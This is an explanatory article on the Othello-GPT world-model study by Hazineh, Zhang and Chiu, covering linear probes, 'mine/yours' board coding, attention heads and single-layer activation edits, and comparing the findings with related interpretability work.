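# "Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers": the Othello-GPT study by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu

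## The game, the network and the question the paper took up

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) is a short study by Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffrey Chiu of Harvard University. It examines Othello-GPT, a small neural network that learns to continue games of Othello from lists of moves and never sees a board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built and named the network in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The Harvard study began as Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang's project report, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*. They posted the paper as a preprint in October 2023 and presented it that year in a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

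Hazineh and colleagues reported that a linear map, which only takes weighted sums, can recover the board from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to describe a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, mainly when the alteration was in the middle of the network. Much smaller networks also represented the board, but they saw no sign that the smallest, which had a single layer, used it. They called what they found a world model, a term others have since disputed.

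### The game

Two players play Othello on a board of eight by eight squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters from a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers from 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. Four discs are on the board at the start: black on d5 and e4, white on d4 and e5. Black moves first, according to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*. (The appendix on rules in Chiu and colleagues gives White the first move, a slip that swaps the names of the colours and changes nothing in the results.)

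A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. All enemy discs enclosed this way, in every direction, flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

An Othello handbook's first chapter, *Rules and notation*, illustrates the rule with the opening f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. The table follows one square, e5, through those six moves.

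| Move | Player | Disc placed on | Discs flipped | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 | white |

White's last move lands on c5 but recolours e5, two squares away, because there is a white disc at the far end of the line, on f5. Black had placed the f5 disc, which turned white only at move 4. The disc on e5 changes colour four times in six moves, but e5 never appears in the list. Later in a game, a single move can flip six discs along one line.

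The list shows directly which squares are full, since these are the four in the centre plus every square that a move has named, but it doesn't show who owns them. Working that out requires replaying the game in order, including the flips. Working out whose turn it is can also require a replay, because the list doesn't record passes.

### The network

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, the equivalent of a word in a language model. The four centre squares need no tokens because nobody plays there. A game is then a sequence of at most 60 tokens, and the network's task is to predict the next one. They generated 20 million training games of legal but otherwise random moves. They also trained a second version on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, but most later work, including the paper by Hazineh and his co-authors, uses random games. Because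 random play doesn't favour good moves over bad ones, the network predicts best by spreading its probability across the legal moves.

The network is a transformer, the same type as the GPT language models, with 8 layers and 8 attention heads in each layer. It first replaces every move in the list with a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors start out random and training adjusts them, so the network has no built-in information that c4 and c5 are neighbours or that there is a grid at all. In each layer, the attention heads bring in information from the vectors at earlier moves, and each head learns its own rule for how much weight to give each move. A small feed-forward network then reworks each vector separately. The layer adds these results to the vector and passes it on.

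The vector at a given move after a given layer is called an activation. It depends only on that move and the moves before it. After layer 8, a final linear map turns the activation at the last move into a score, or logit, for each possible next move. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts all the network's weights to make the move that came next in the game a little more probable, and the network receives no other information about Othello.

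### Surface statistics or a world model

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and by 2022 they could write code and solve logic puzzles. Researchers disagreed about what these abilities showed, and that disagreement motivated the study of this much smaller network.

One camp held that prediction teaches a model only which words tend to go together. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that the training data contain linguistic form but no meaning, so a language model can only be "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a case that shows why this suspicion was reasonable. The language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers then noticed that certain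 words in the answer options, such as "not", made the right choice easier to guess. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

Li and colleagues used the name "surface statistics" for correlations of this sort, which can produce good predictions without reflecting the process that generated the data. They contrasted these with a world model, an understandable model of that process inside the network. There were already some hints of such models. One group, for example, had found that BERT's activations bear a geometric relation to the standard three-dimensional space of colours. The field was split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% agreed that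 it could and 49% disagreed.

More tests on ordinary text were unlikely to settle the question. A large model can absorb so many correlations that, as Mitchell and Krakauer point out, any test might contain some that allow a near-perfect score without understanding. There is also no agreed record of the "world" behind a paragraph of English to compare with the model's internal state. In a board game, the world is the board, and a short program can compute its state from the moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, had already trained transformers on chess moves and used simple prompts to test how well they tracked the position. Their evidence came from the models' answers, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to look at the activations.

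In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li explained the plan with a parable he credits to his co-author Martin Wattenberg. A crow outside a window hears two people calling out Othello moves, and after many games it begins to call out legal moves of its own. It could just be repeating patterns of sound. Then someone finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. If a prankster rearranges the seeds and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that the crow is using them to choose its moves.

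### What Li and colleagues found

Li and colleagues tested whether the network predicted legal moves by checking its most probable next move at every step of games it had not seen. That move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, they trained another on data without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate was 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole games, but the network could still rely on subtler correlations that carry over from one opening to another.

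They looked for the seeds with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and learns to predict some fact about the situation, while the network stays frozen. Here the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the activation and *W* a table of learned weights, so each prediction rests on weighted sums of the activation's 512 numbers. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine information in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at each layer of the network.

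| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
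| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's 20% error rate is only slightly better than guessing the colour of each disc at random. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, and it is easy to tell which ones from the moves, so a probe that identified the occupied squares but guessed the colours would get about 23% of squares wrong. The nonlinear probe's error rate fell to 1.7% at layer 7. It could not have worked out the board from the moves by itself, because on an untrained network, whose activations also carry traces of the moves, it did hardly better than the linear one. Training had put something into the activations that made the board easy to recover.

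Editing the network's representation of the board was harder than reading it. To flip a disc, Li and colleagues held the nonlinear probe fixed and changed the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. Each step follows the rule *x* ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the target board and *α* sets the step size. They edited only the activation at the latest move, but in their best setting they did so after layer 4 and again after every later layer. They reasoned that a single edit was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still encode the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

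Li and colleagues scored the result by counting mistakes. If the edited board allowed *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. The average over 1,000 positions was 2.68 mistakes without an edit and 0.12 with one. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the target was a board that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more telling because no training game could have shown the network which moves follow from such a board. The researchers also flipped discs one at a time to see which ones a given prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal.

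They concluded that Othello-GPT has and uses a representation of the board, and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes this work and a follow-up as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models.

### The questions the Harvard authors raised

Chiu and colleagues accepted most of this and doubted the nonlinear part. They first asked whether some other description of the board is linear in the activations, and whether it fully determines the logits. They expected one partly because the network computes its logits from the last activation by a linear map, so information it uses ought to be in a form that such a map can extract. They also worried that a probe with a hidden layer is powerful enough to "hallucinate" a board that the network does not itself represent. The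 first reason is suggestive but not conclusive, because the final map only has to recover which moves are legal, and the board could be stored in earlier layers in some other form. By the time of the report, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had already found a linear board by asking whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. He described it in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post that Chiu and colleagues credit with directly influencing their work.

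Their second question was whether they could edit the network's representation of the board at a single layer. Li and colleagues had overwritten the activation at one layer and at all the layers after it, which made it impossible to tell which layer mattered. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu suspected that this was necessary only because of how the earlier study described the board. With a linear description, editing one layer might be enough, and they could then compare layers to see where in the network the board influences the next move.

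The third question was new. Earlier studies had all used a network with eight layers and eight heads per layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu asked whether a smaller network, trained in the same way on the same kind of games, would still form an internal representation of the board. If it didn't, it would lack one possible reason for the larger network's success on games it had never seen. They trained networks with between one and eight layers and either one or eight heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, made legal moves about 95% of the time.

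## What it means for the board to be encoded linearly

Hazineh and colleagues trained one linear probe for each layer of the network. The probe turns the 512 numbers of an activation into 192 scores, one for each of three possible labels on each of the 64 squares, and picks the label with the highest score for each square. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant, so a probe has 98,496 parameters. The board is linearly encoded at a layer if one fixed linear probe can read it from new activations, in any game and after any number of moves.

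An activation is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and a weighted sum of its coordinates measures how far the point lies along one direction. A linear encoding therefore has a direction for each fact, such as "the disc on c4 is mine". Two directions per square are enough, because only the differences between the three scores matter. One separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the two owners. Nanda points out that the whole board then takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions, which is a large share.

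The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store information this way. It is plausible because the parts of a transformer start by taking weighted sums of the activation, so a later layer can extract a linearly encoded fact directly.

### The accuracies

The Harvard group trained their probes on more than a million games, each supplying 59 pairs of an activation and a board. They labelled the boards with two codings. Colour coding, which Li and colleagues had used, marks each square black, white or empty. Relative coding marks it mine, yours or empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes classified correctly in games held back from training. The last column converts the relative-coding percentages into wrong squares per board.

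| Layer | Colour coding | Relative coding | Wrong squares per board, relative coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 0.3 |

With colour coding, the probe gets about 16 squares per board wrong at every layer, but with relative coding it improves steadily and from layer 6 onwards makes about one mistake in every three boards. Both columns come from the same network and the same kind of probe, so they differ only in the labels.

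### Why the labels decide the result

In the opening traced earlier, the disc on e5 stays black from move 3 to move 5. Its relative label goes from "yours" to "mine" and back to "yours", because the player about to move is first White, then Black, then White again. A disc that nobody flips therefore changes its relative label every turn. Relative labels suit the network, which has to predict the moves of both sides, because the rule for a legal move is the same for Black and White once the discs are sorted into "mine" and "yours".

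A linear probe can succeed with one set of labels and fail with the other because the two sets are related by a product. Let *p* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let *r* be +1 if a given disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then *p* × *r*.

| About to move | Disc is | *p* | *r* | *p* × *r* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
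| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose a linear formula *ap* + *br* + *k* is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. In the two black cases, its values are *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k*. These add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. In the two white cases, its values are *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k*, which also add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. Since *k* cannot be both, no such formula exists. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of something a linear classifier cannot learn.

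A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour, because |*p* + *r*| − 1 gives the right answer in all four cases and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe used by Li and colleagues had done something similar, reading two linear features and combining them. If so, the nonlinear step was in the probe, not in the network's representation of the board.

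The algebra alone doesn't rule out a linear encoding of colour, because an activation can hold much more than *p* and *r*. The network could also have computed each disc's colour and stored it along a separate direction, where the colour probe would have found it. The probe's flat 75% accuracy is evidence that the network does not do this.

Choosing new labels after the first ones failed also carries a risk, since a determined search might turn up some description that fits. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu acknowledge that guessing the right representation plays a crucial role in this kind of analysis. The risk is small here because converting one coding into the other requires only knowing whose turn it is, so the new labels don't help with the hard part, keeping track of the flips.

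### Who found the linear board

Nanda published the finding in March 2023, seven months before the Harvard paper. He had noticed that some of the network's neurons were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on d1 together with a black disc on e2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. This led him to train separate linear probes for odd and even moves, which were almost exact negatives of each other. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation underneath the nonlinear probe's results, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

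Hazineh and colleagues write that Nanda's post showed the potential for a linear encoding, "albeit without an interpretable representation". This seems to conflict with the post's opening summary, where Nanda writes that the network represents "this cell has my colour". They may have been referring to his use of two probes with black and white labels, but he interpreted both in terms of mine and yours. He also wrote that a single probe, with the labels swapped on alternate turns, would have been cleaner, and the Harvard group later trained one. In the group's earlier project report, Chiu and colleagues give Nanda more credit, stating that he made the observation first and that the two representations are equivalent.

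Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg gave a fuller account in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (September 2023), a month before the Harvard paper. They measured relative coding at all eight layers and obtained accuracies from 90.9% to 99.6%, within 0.1 percentage points of the Harvard figures at every layer. They used the network that Li and colleagues had released, whereas the Harvard group describe training their own, so the agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on a particular training run.

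The two papers disagree about colour coding at the first layer, where Nanda and colleagues report 62.2% and the Harvard group reports 75.7%. This is probably because the rows are shifted in Nanda and colleagues' September table, so that the colour figures start one step earlier, before the first layer has processed the input. The nonlinear colour probe in the same table also starts low, at 63.4%, then jumps to 88.6%, almost exactly the figure Li and colleagues reported after layer 1.

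### Smaller networks

The Harvard group compared five networks, from 1L1H (one layer with one attention head) to 8L8H, and tested each on 29,500 predictions from 500 new games. The smallest predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the other four did so between 98.6% and 99.9% of the time.

Hazineh and colleagues then trained relative-coding probes for every layer of every network. Accuracy depended on the layer's depth and hardly at all on the network's size. For example, the first layer of a one-layer network gave about the same accuracy as the first layer of a network with four or eight layers. A probe on the smallest network's single layer should therefore read roughly 91% of squares correctly. They concluded that even this network linearly encodes information about the board.

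### Attention heads that follow one player

Some of this information can be traced to the attention heads. Hazineh and colleagues found many heads that attend to every second move, and so to the moves of one player. They call a head "yours" if it attends to the moves of the player who has just moved, and "mine" if it attends to those of the player about to move. They also found heads that attend only to the first move of the game and heads that attend only to one of the last two. The table shows the percentage of each type in the 8L8H network.

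| Layer | Mine | Yours | First move | Last moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu write that layers 1 to 4 contain only "mine" and "yours" heads, but by their own count three of the eight heads in layer 1 and two of the eight in layer 2 are neither. The pattern is clearest in layers 3 to 5 and is mostly gone by layer 7. Among the "mine" and "yours" heads, those in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend mostly to recent moves.

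The paper and the project report by Chiu and colleagues appear to illustrate these heads with the same example, but the paper attributes it to the 8L8H network and the report to a one-layer network with eight heads. One of the captions is presumably wrong. This matters little, because both documents describe such heads in both networks, and Nanda and colleagues independently found them in the network released by Li's group. In that network, five of the eight first-layer heads follow a single player, the same number as in the Harvard network.

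These heads suggest how relative coding begins. Each move specifies a square, so a head that attends only to my moves can add them up to record the squares where I have placed discs. This requires no information about colour. Nanda and colleagues traced the same process for empty squares. A linear probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads have acted, and with 98.9% accuracy immediately afterwards. This process cannot account for flips, because a flipped disc no longer belongs to the player who placed it.

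### How much the moves give away

So a high accuracy may not show that the network has worked out the flips, because a probe could score well just by reading who placed each disc. The usual safeguard is to compare with an untrained network, but the published figures do not help much for relative coding. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for an untrained network, less than the 53% a probe would get by calling every square empty.

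Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a better baseline. Garg trained classifiers to predict the board from summaries of the move list, without using Othello-GPT, and called their best accuracy a floor. The simplest summary contained only the number of moves played and the position of the square, and gave 62% accuracy. Adding details of the last few moves raised this to 66%. The richest summary also recorded whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and it gave 80% accuracy in colour coding and 81% in relative coding.

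Against this floor, the two codings look very different. Garg's linear colour probe scored 74.5% at its best layer, so it did worse than a classifier that knew nothing about flips. Part of that gap arises because the best classifier for the floor was a nonlinear one, but a linear classifier given the same summary still reached 76%. The 75% in the Harvard table is therefore no evidence that the network tracks the board. The linear probe for relative coding scored 98.6%. Garg expresses this as a share of the distance between the floor and a perfect score:

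(probe accuracy − floor) / (100% − floor)

The result is 92%. Nearly all of what flips add to the board is present in the activations in linear form.

Garg gives figures only for the best layer, but we can do the same calculation for the first. Its accuracy of 90.8% is about halfway between a floor of 81% and a perfect score. The estimate is rough, because the two studies used different networks and Garg trained on far fewer games. The floor could also be higher than 81%. Garg notes that a summary that approximated flips with rules of thumb would raise it, and one layer of a transformer might well contain such rules.

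The estimate applies equally to the one-layer network, whose probe accuracy is similar. That network appears to hold more than a record of who played where, but much less than the full board, so saying it encodes "the board" overstates the result. Since the first layer already identifies nearly all the empty squares, most of the probe's six or so errors per board must be about who owns a disc. With about 30 discs on an average board, the probe gets the owner wrong for roughly one disc in six.

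The gap closes in deeper layers, which is consistent with another result from Nanda and colleagues. They trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. The F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, rose from 0.75 at the first layer to 0.97 at the sixth. The network thus linearly encodes both the flips and the resulting board.

### Structure shared between the squares

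A linear probe learns three directions for each of the 64 squares separately, and its design doesn't reflect that squares such as c4 and c5 are neighbours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions have something in common.

They built a more restricted probe in which each square has one short list of numbers, **r**, and each label (mine, yours or empty) has another, **f**. A linear map shared by the whole board turns the activation into a table of numbers, **B**, and the score for a given square and label is **r**ᵀ**Bf**. The probe is still linear because each score is a weighted sum of the activation, but training can no longer set the direction for each combination of square and label independently. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the probe had 57.5% as many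 parameters as an ordinary linear probe and still reached 99% accuracy. A standard compression of the ordinary probe to the same size reached 85%.

The lists of numbers for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. Of the squares whose lists were most similar to a given square's, about 60% were its actual neighbours. Some resemblance to the board could come from the design of the probe or from the way discs cluster in real games. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations in which every combination of square and label had a random direction. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity for Othello-GPT, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. This shows that the network's directions for different squares are related, and that the relations partly follow the geometry of the board,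 which the network was never shown. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself builds its board out of separate codes for squares and owners.

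## What it means for the network to use the board

A probe can show that an activation contains the board, but not that the later layers use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) gives an example. Suppose an activation has two parts, one of which holds a perfect copy of the board, and the later layers compute the next move only from the other part. A probe would read the board without error, yet erasing that copy would not change the predicted move. This is a real risk because a linear map from a 512-dimensional space is flexible enough to pick out facts that the network never uses.

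The usual test is to change the board in the activation and see whether the predicted moves change to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg distinguish two possible results. Let *g* be the map that reads the board from an activation *z*, and let *f* be the rest of the network, which turns *z* into logits. The board is causally complete if some function *φ* satisfies *f*(*z*) = *φ*(*g*(*z*)), so that two activations with the same board always produce the same logits. It is causal in a weaker sense if it determines some feature of the output, such as which moves score highly. Chiu and colleagues aimed for the stronger result and wrote that the board representation can "fully prescribe and control" the network's predictions.

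### Editing one layer at a time

Hazineh and colleagues made each edit in five steps:

1. Run the network on a list of moves as far as the chosen layer, and take the activation *z* at the last move.
2. Use that layer's probe to read the board *s* from *z*.
3. Choose a different board *s*′.
4. Use gradient descent, as in the original study, to find an activation *z*′ from which the probe reads *s*′.
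5. Put *z*′ in place of *z*, leave the activations at all earlier moves alone, and let the remaining layers finish.

Step 4 has many solutions. The probe computes 192 scores from 512 numbers, so at least 320 dimensions of the activation have no effect on its scores. Plain gradient descent never moves along those dimensions, because each step is a weighted sum of the probe's directions, so *z*′ keeps the starting vector's values there. Starting from *z* therefore preserves everything else the network had stored about the real game, including any progress towards choosing a move, while starting from a random vector loses all of it.

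Neither the paper nor the project report specifies the starting point, which makes failed edits hard to interpret. An edit could fail because the later layers don't use the board, because information left over from the real game outweighed the edit, or because the edit destroyed other information the later layers use.

### The two tests

The first test produces a saliency map, a picture of which discs matter for a particular move. The researchers picked a move, flipped the discs on the board one at a time by editing layer 6, and recorded how much the move's logit changed each time. They chose layer 6 after noticing that the maps' quality varied from layer to layer. Flips that would make an illegal move legal raised its logit, and flips that would make a legal move illegal lowered it. Li, Hopkins and their co-authors had drawn similar maps, but with edits at several layers. Hazineh and colleagues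 call this evidence qualitative.

For a quantitative test, the researchers took pairs of games that were identical up to the last move. After Black opens with f5, for example, White can reply f6 or f4. The resulting boards differ on four squares: e4, e5, f4 and f6. Black can then play c4, d3, e6 or f7 after f6, and c3, d3, e3, f3 or g3 after f4, so only d3 is legal on both boards. The researchers would give the network the game ending in f4 and edit one activation so that the probe's output matches the board after f6. If the network uses the board, its logits should now resemble those it produces for the game ending in f6.

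They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which equals 1 when two lists of logits point in the same direction. The logits for two such games are fairly similar even without an edit, so the relevant figure is how much the edit increases the similarity. They averaged this increase over 50 games for each layer and game length.

The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect at the last two layers, although the probes there are among the most accurate. The 4L1H network showed much the same pattern as 8L8H, including weak effects at its last two layers. A network therefore doesn't need eight layers or several attention heads per layer to use the board causally. The edits failed in the 1L1H network.

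### The one-layer network

Hazineh and colleagues conclude that deep networks use the board to make predictions and shallow ones do not. The result for the one-layer network can't support the claim about shallow networks, because the network's single probe reads the activation after its single layer, when the only computation left is the final linear map from activation to logits.

A linear map cannot compute legal moves from a board. I can play e6 by capturing a disc on e5 only if e6 is empty, e5 is yours and e4 is mine (or the line continues through more of your discs to one of mine). But under a linear map, a given change to e5 shifts the logit for e6 by the same amount whatever is on e4. If the one-layer network uses the board, it must do so in its feed-forward network, which has already run by the time of the edit. The edit would fail whether or not the network had used the board, so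 its failure is no evidence either way.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) found a similar exception in an eight-layer network trained on two versions of Othello. The rules were the same in both, but one version scrambled the names of the squares. The researchers gave the network an ordinary game and applied a fixed rotation to its activations after a chosen layer. When they chose any layer except the eighth, the network predicted the right moves in the scrambled names with near-perfect accuracy. After the eighth layer, the network has already computed its answer, and an edit can only rearrange it.

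Chiu and colleagues acknowledged that the edits probably failed because the probe could only be applied to the last layer, but they still suggested that the network might succeed by memorisation. The later paper repeats the negative conclusion without the caveat. On their conference poster, Hazineh and colleagues made the milder claim that deeper networks are better at using the board causally. Even this claim is too strong, because the four-layer and eight-layer networks behaved alike and the one-layer result is uninformative. A fairer test would edit the activation inside the layer, after the attention heads and before the feed-forward network.

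### Why edits fail in the last layers

The same argument applies exactly to layer 8 of the full network, where only the final linear map remains. It doesn't apply to layer 7, because the next layer's attention heads and feed-forward network could turn an edited board into new moves.

A measurement by Nanda and colleagues suggests why that layer doesn't do so. They applied the final linear map to activations from earlier layers, as if the network had stopped there. The top-scoring move was illegal 21.5% of the time after layer 1, 4.9% after layer 5, 1.5% after layer 6 and 0.4% after layer 7. By layer 6, the activation already contains scores for the moves in the form the final map uses, so an edit that replaces the board but leaves these scores in place comes too late. The measurement is lenient because it checks only the top move, and the last layers may still improve the scores of the other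 moves.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu suggest a related explanation, which is that the board is complete by the middle layers and the network mostly relies on the information there to choose its moves. Early completion alone wouldn't explain the failure, because later layers could still read the board, but reliance on the middle layers would. The early appearance of move scores supports this.

Replacing an entire activation has a different effect from editing only the part a probe reads. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose board moves. At layer 25 of 28, the researchers replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a paired board that had a different best move. The model then chose the paired board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. An activation from an unrelated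 board changed the prediction in only 12 cases, so the effect was not just general disruption. The replacement changed nothing at layers 13, 17 and 21.

Replacing a whole activation late in that model can work because the activation contains any move already computed, as well as the board. In Othello-GPT, swapping the whole activation after layer 8 would reproduce the other game's logits exactly. The Harvard edit at that point barely changed the logits, so the directions that the layer-8 probe uses must have little influence on the final map's output, even though they describe the board almost perfectly.

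### Why early edits fade

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2023) is a University of Chicago report that also tested edits at one layer at a time. Baldwin trained a new network on 5 million games and overwrote the entire board with one from a different game. The edits used the pseudo-inverse of the probe, a matrix that converts a set of desired scores back into an activation. This discards everything in the original activation, including anything the probe doesn't read.

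In about 28,000 trials, edits to the network's representation of the board worked best at layers 4 and 5, although probes for the board were most accurate at layer 6. Garg also chose layer 6 for relative-coding probes on the network released by Li's group.

When Baldwin edited too early, the board mostly reverted to the real one in later layers, which still draw on the unedited activations at earlier moves. When Baldwin edited too late, the new activation lacked information the network needed to work out legal moves.

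Another of Baldwin's experiments shows the network rebuilding its board. A linear probe could identify whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy, so Baldwin reversed the probe's direction after layer 1. The board that the probes read didn't change immediately, but over the next few layers the network recomputed it from the other player's point of view, with some errors. In the example shown, the predicted moves were nearly right for the other player, but two illegal moves also received high probability. When Baldwin reversed the direction after layer 3 instead, the network could still recover a fairly coherent board.

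The network may therefore use the board in an early layer even if edits there have a weak effect. Edits in the middle layers come late enough to persist and early enough to influence the moves. This finding is narrower than Hazineh and colleagues' claim that the network develops and uses its semantic understanding about halfway through.

### How many layers an edit needs

The Harvard group had hoped that editing a single layer would change the predictions properly, but Nanda and colleagues, who also used linear directions, found that they had to edit more than one. Their edit is *x*′ = *x* + *α***d**, where **d** is the probe's direction for the desired label and *α* sets the strength. To change a disc's label from "yours" to "mine", for example, they pushed the activation in the "mine" direction at every layer.

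Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu counted mistakes the same way as the original study. Flipping a disc reduced the average from 2.72 mistakes to 0.10. Erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02, which is striking because squares never become empty again in a real game. They also tested the direction that marks discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the average from 1.69 mistakes to 0.49, so the network also uses its record of flips.

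Nanda and colleagues give two possible reasons why editing a single layer wasn't enough. Each layer adds to the activation without deleting what is already there, so old information may remain available. Later layers may also compensate for damage to earlier ones, as other researchers have found in language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that single-layer edits had a positive effect in the original Othello-GPT study, but a weaker one than edits at several layers. They attribute the difference to information leaking in from earlier moves.

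The studies agree better than they seem to, because they set their edits different tasks and score them differently.

| Study | Change to the board | Layers edited together | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one disc flipped | 4 to 8 | illegal and missed moves | 2.68 to 0.12 |
| Nanda and colleagues | one disc flipped | all | illegal and missed moves | 2.72 to 0.10 |
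| Hazineh and colleagues | board after a different last move | one | gain in cosine similarity of logits | best in middle layers |
| Baldwin | board from a different game | one | probability given to illegal moves | best at layers 4 and 5 |

Counting mistakes is a strict measure, because every legal move must rank above every illegal one. A partial shift is enough to raise cosine similarity. Baldwin's measure penalises illegal moves but not missed legal ones, so a network that missed half the legal moves could still get a perfect score. A single-layer edit might therefore look successful on these two measures and still leave several mistakes.

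The Harvard test also avoids much of the leakage. Two games that differ only in their last move have identical activations at every earlier position, so those activations don't conflict with the edited board. When researchers instead flip a single disc, many earlier activations may still record its old colour. This could explain why editing one layer seemed to be enough for Hazineh and colleagues but not for Nanda and colleagues.

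It can't be the whole explanation, because Baldwin replaced the board with one from an unrelated game and still got coherent predictions. In another of Baldwin's examples, flipping two discs at layer 4 alone changed the predictions almost perfectly, after some tuning of the edit's strength. According to Baldwin, Nanda's blog post had already reported single-layer edits, but the newly legal moves received much lower probability than the original ones. The Harvard group's contribution was to compare layers, game lengths and network sizes systematically.

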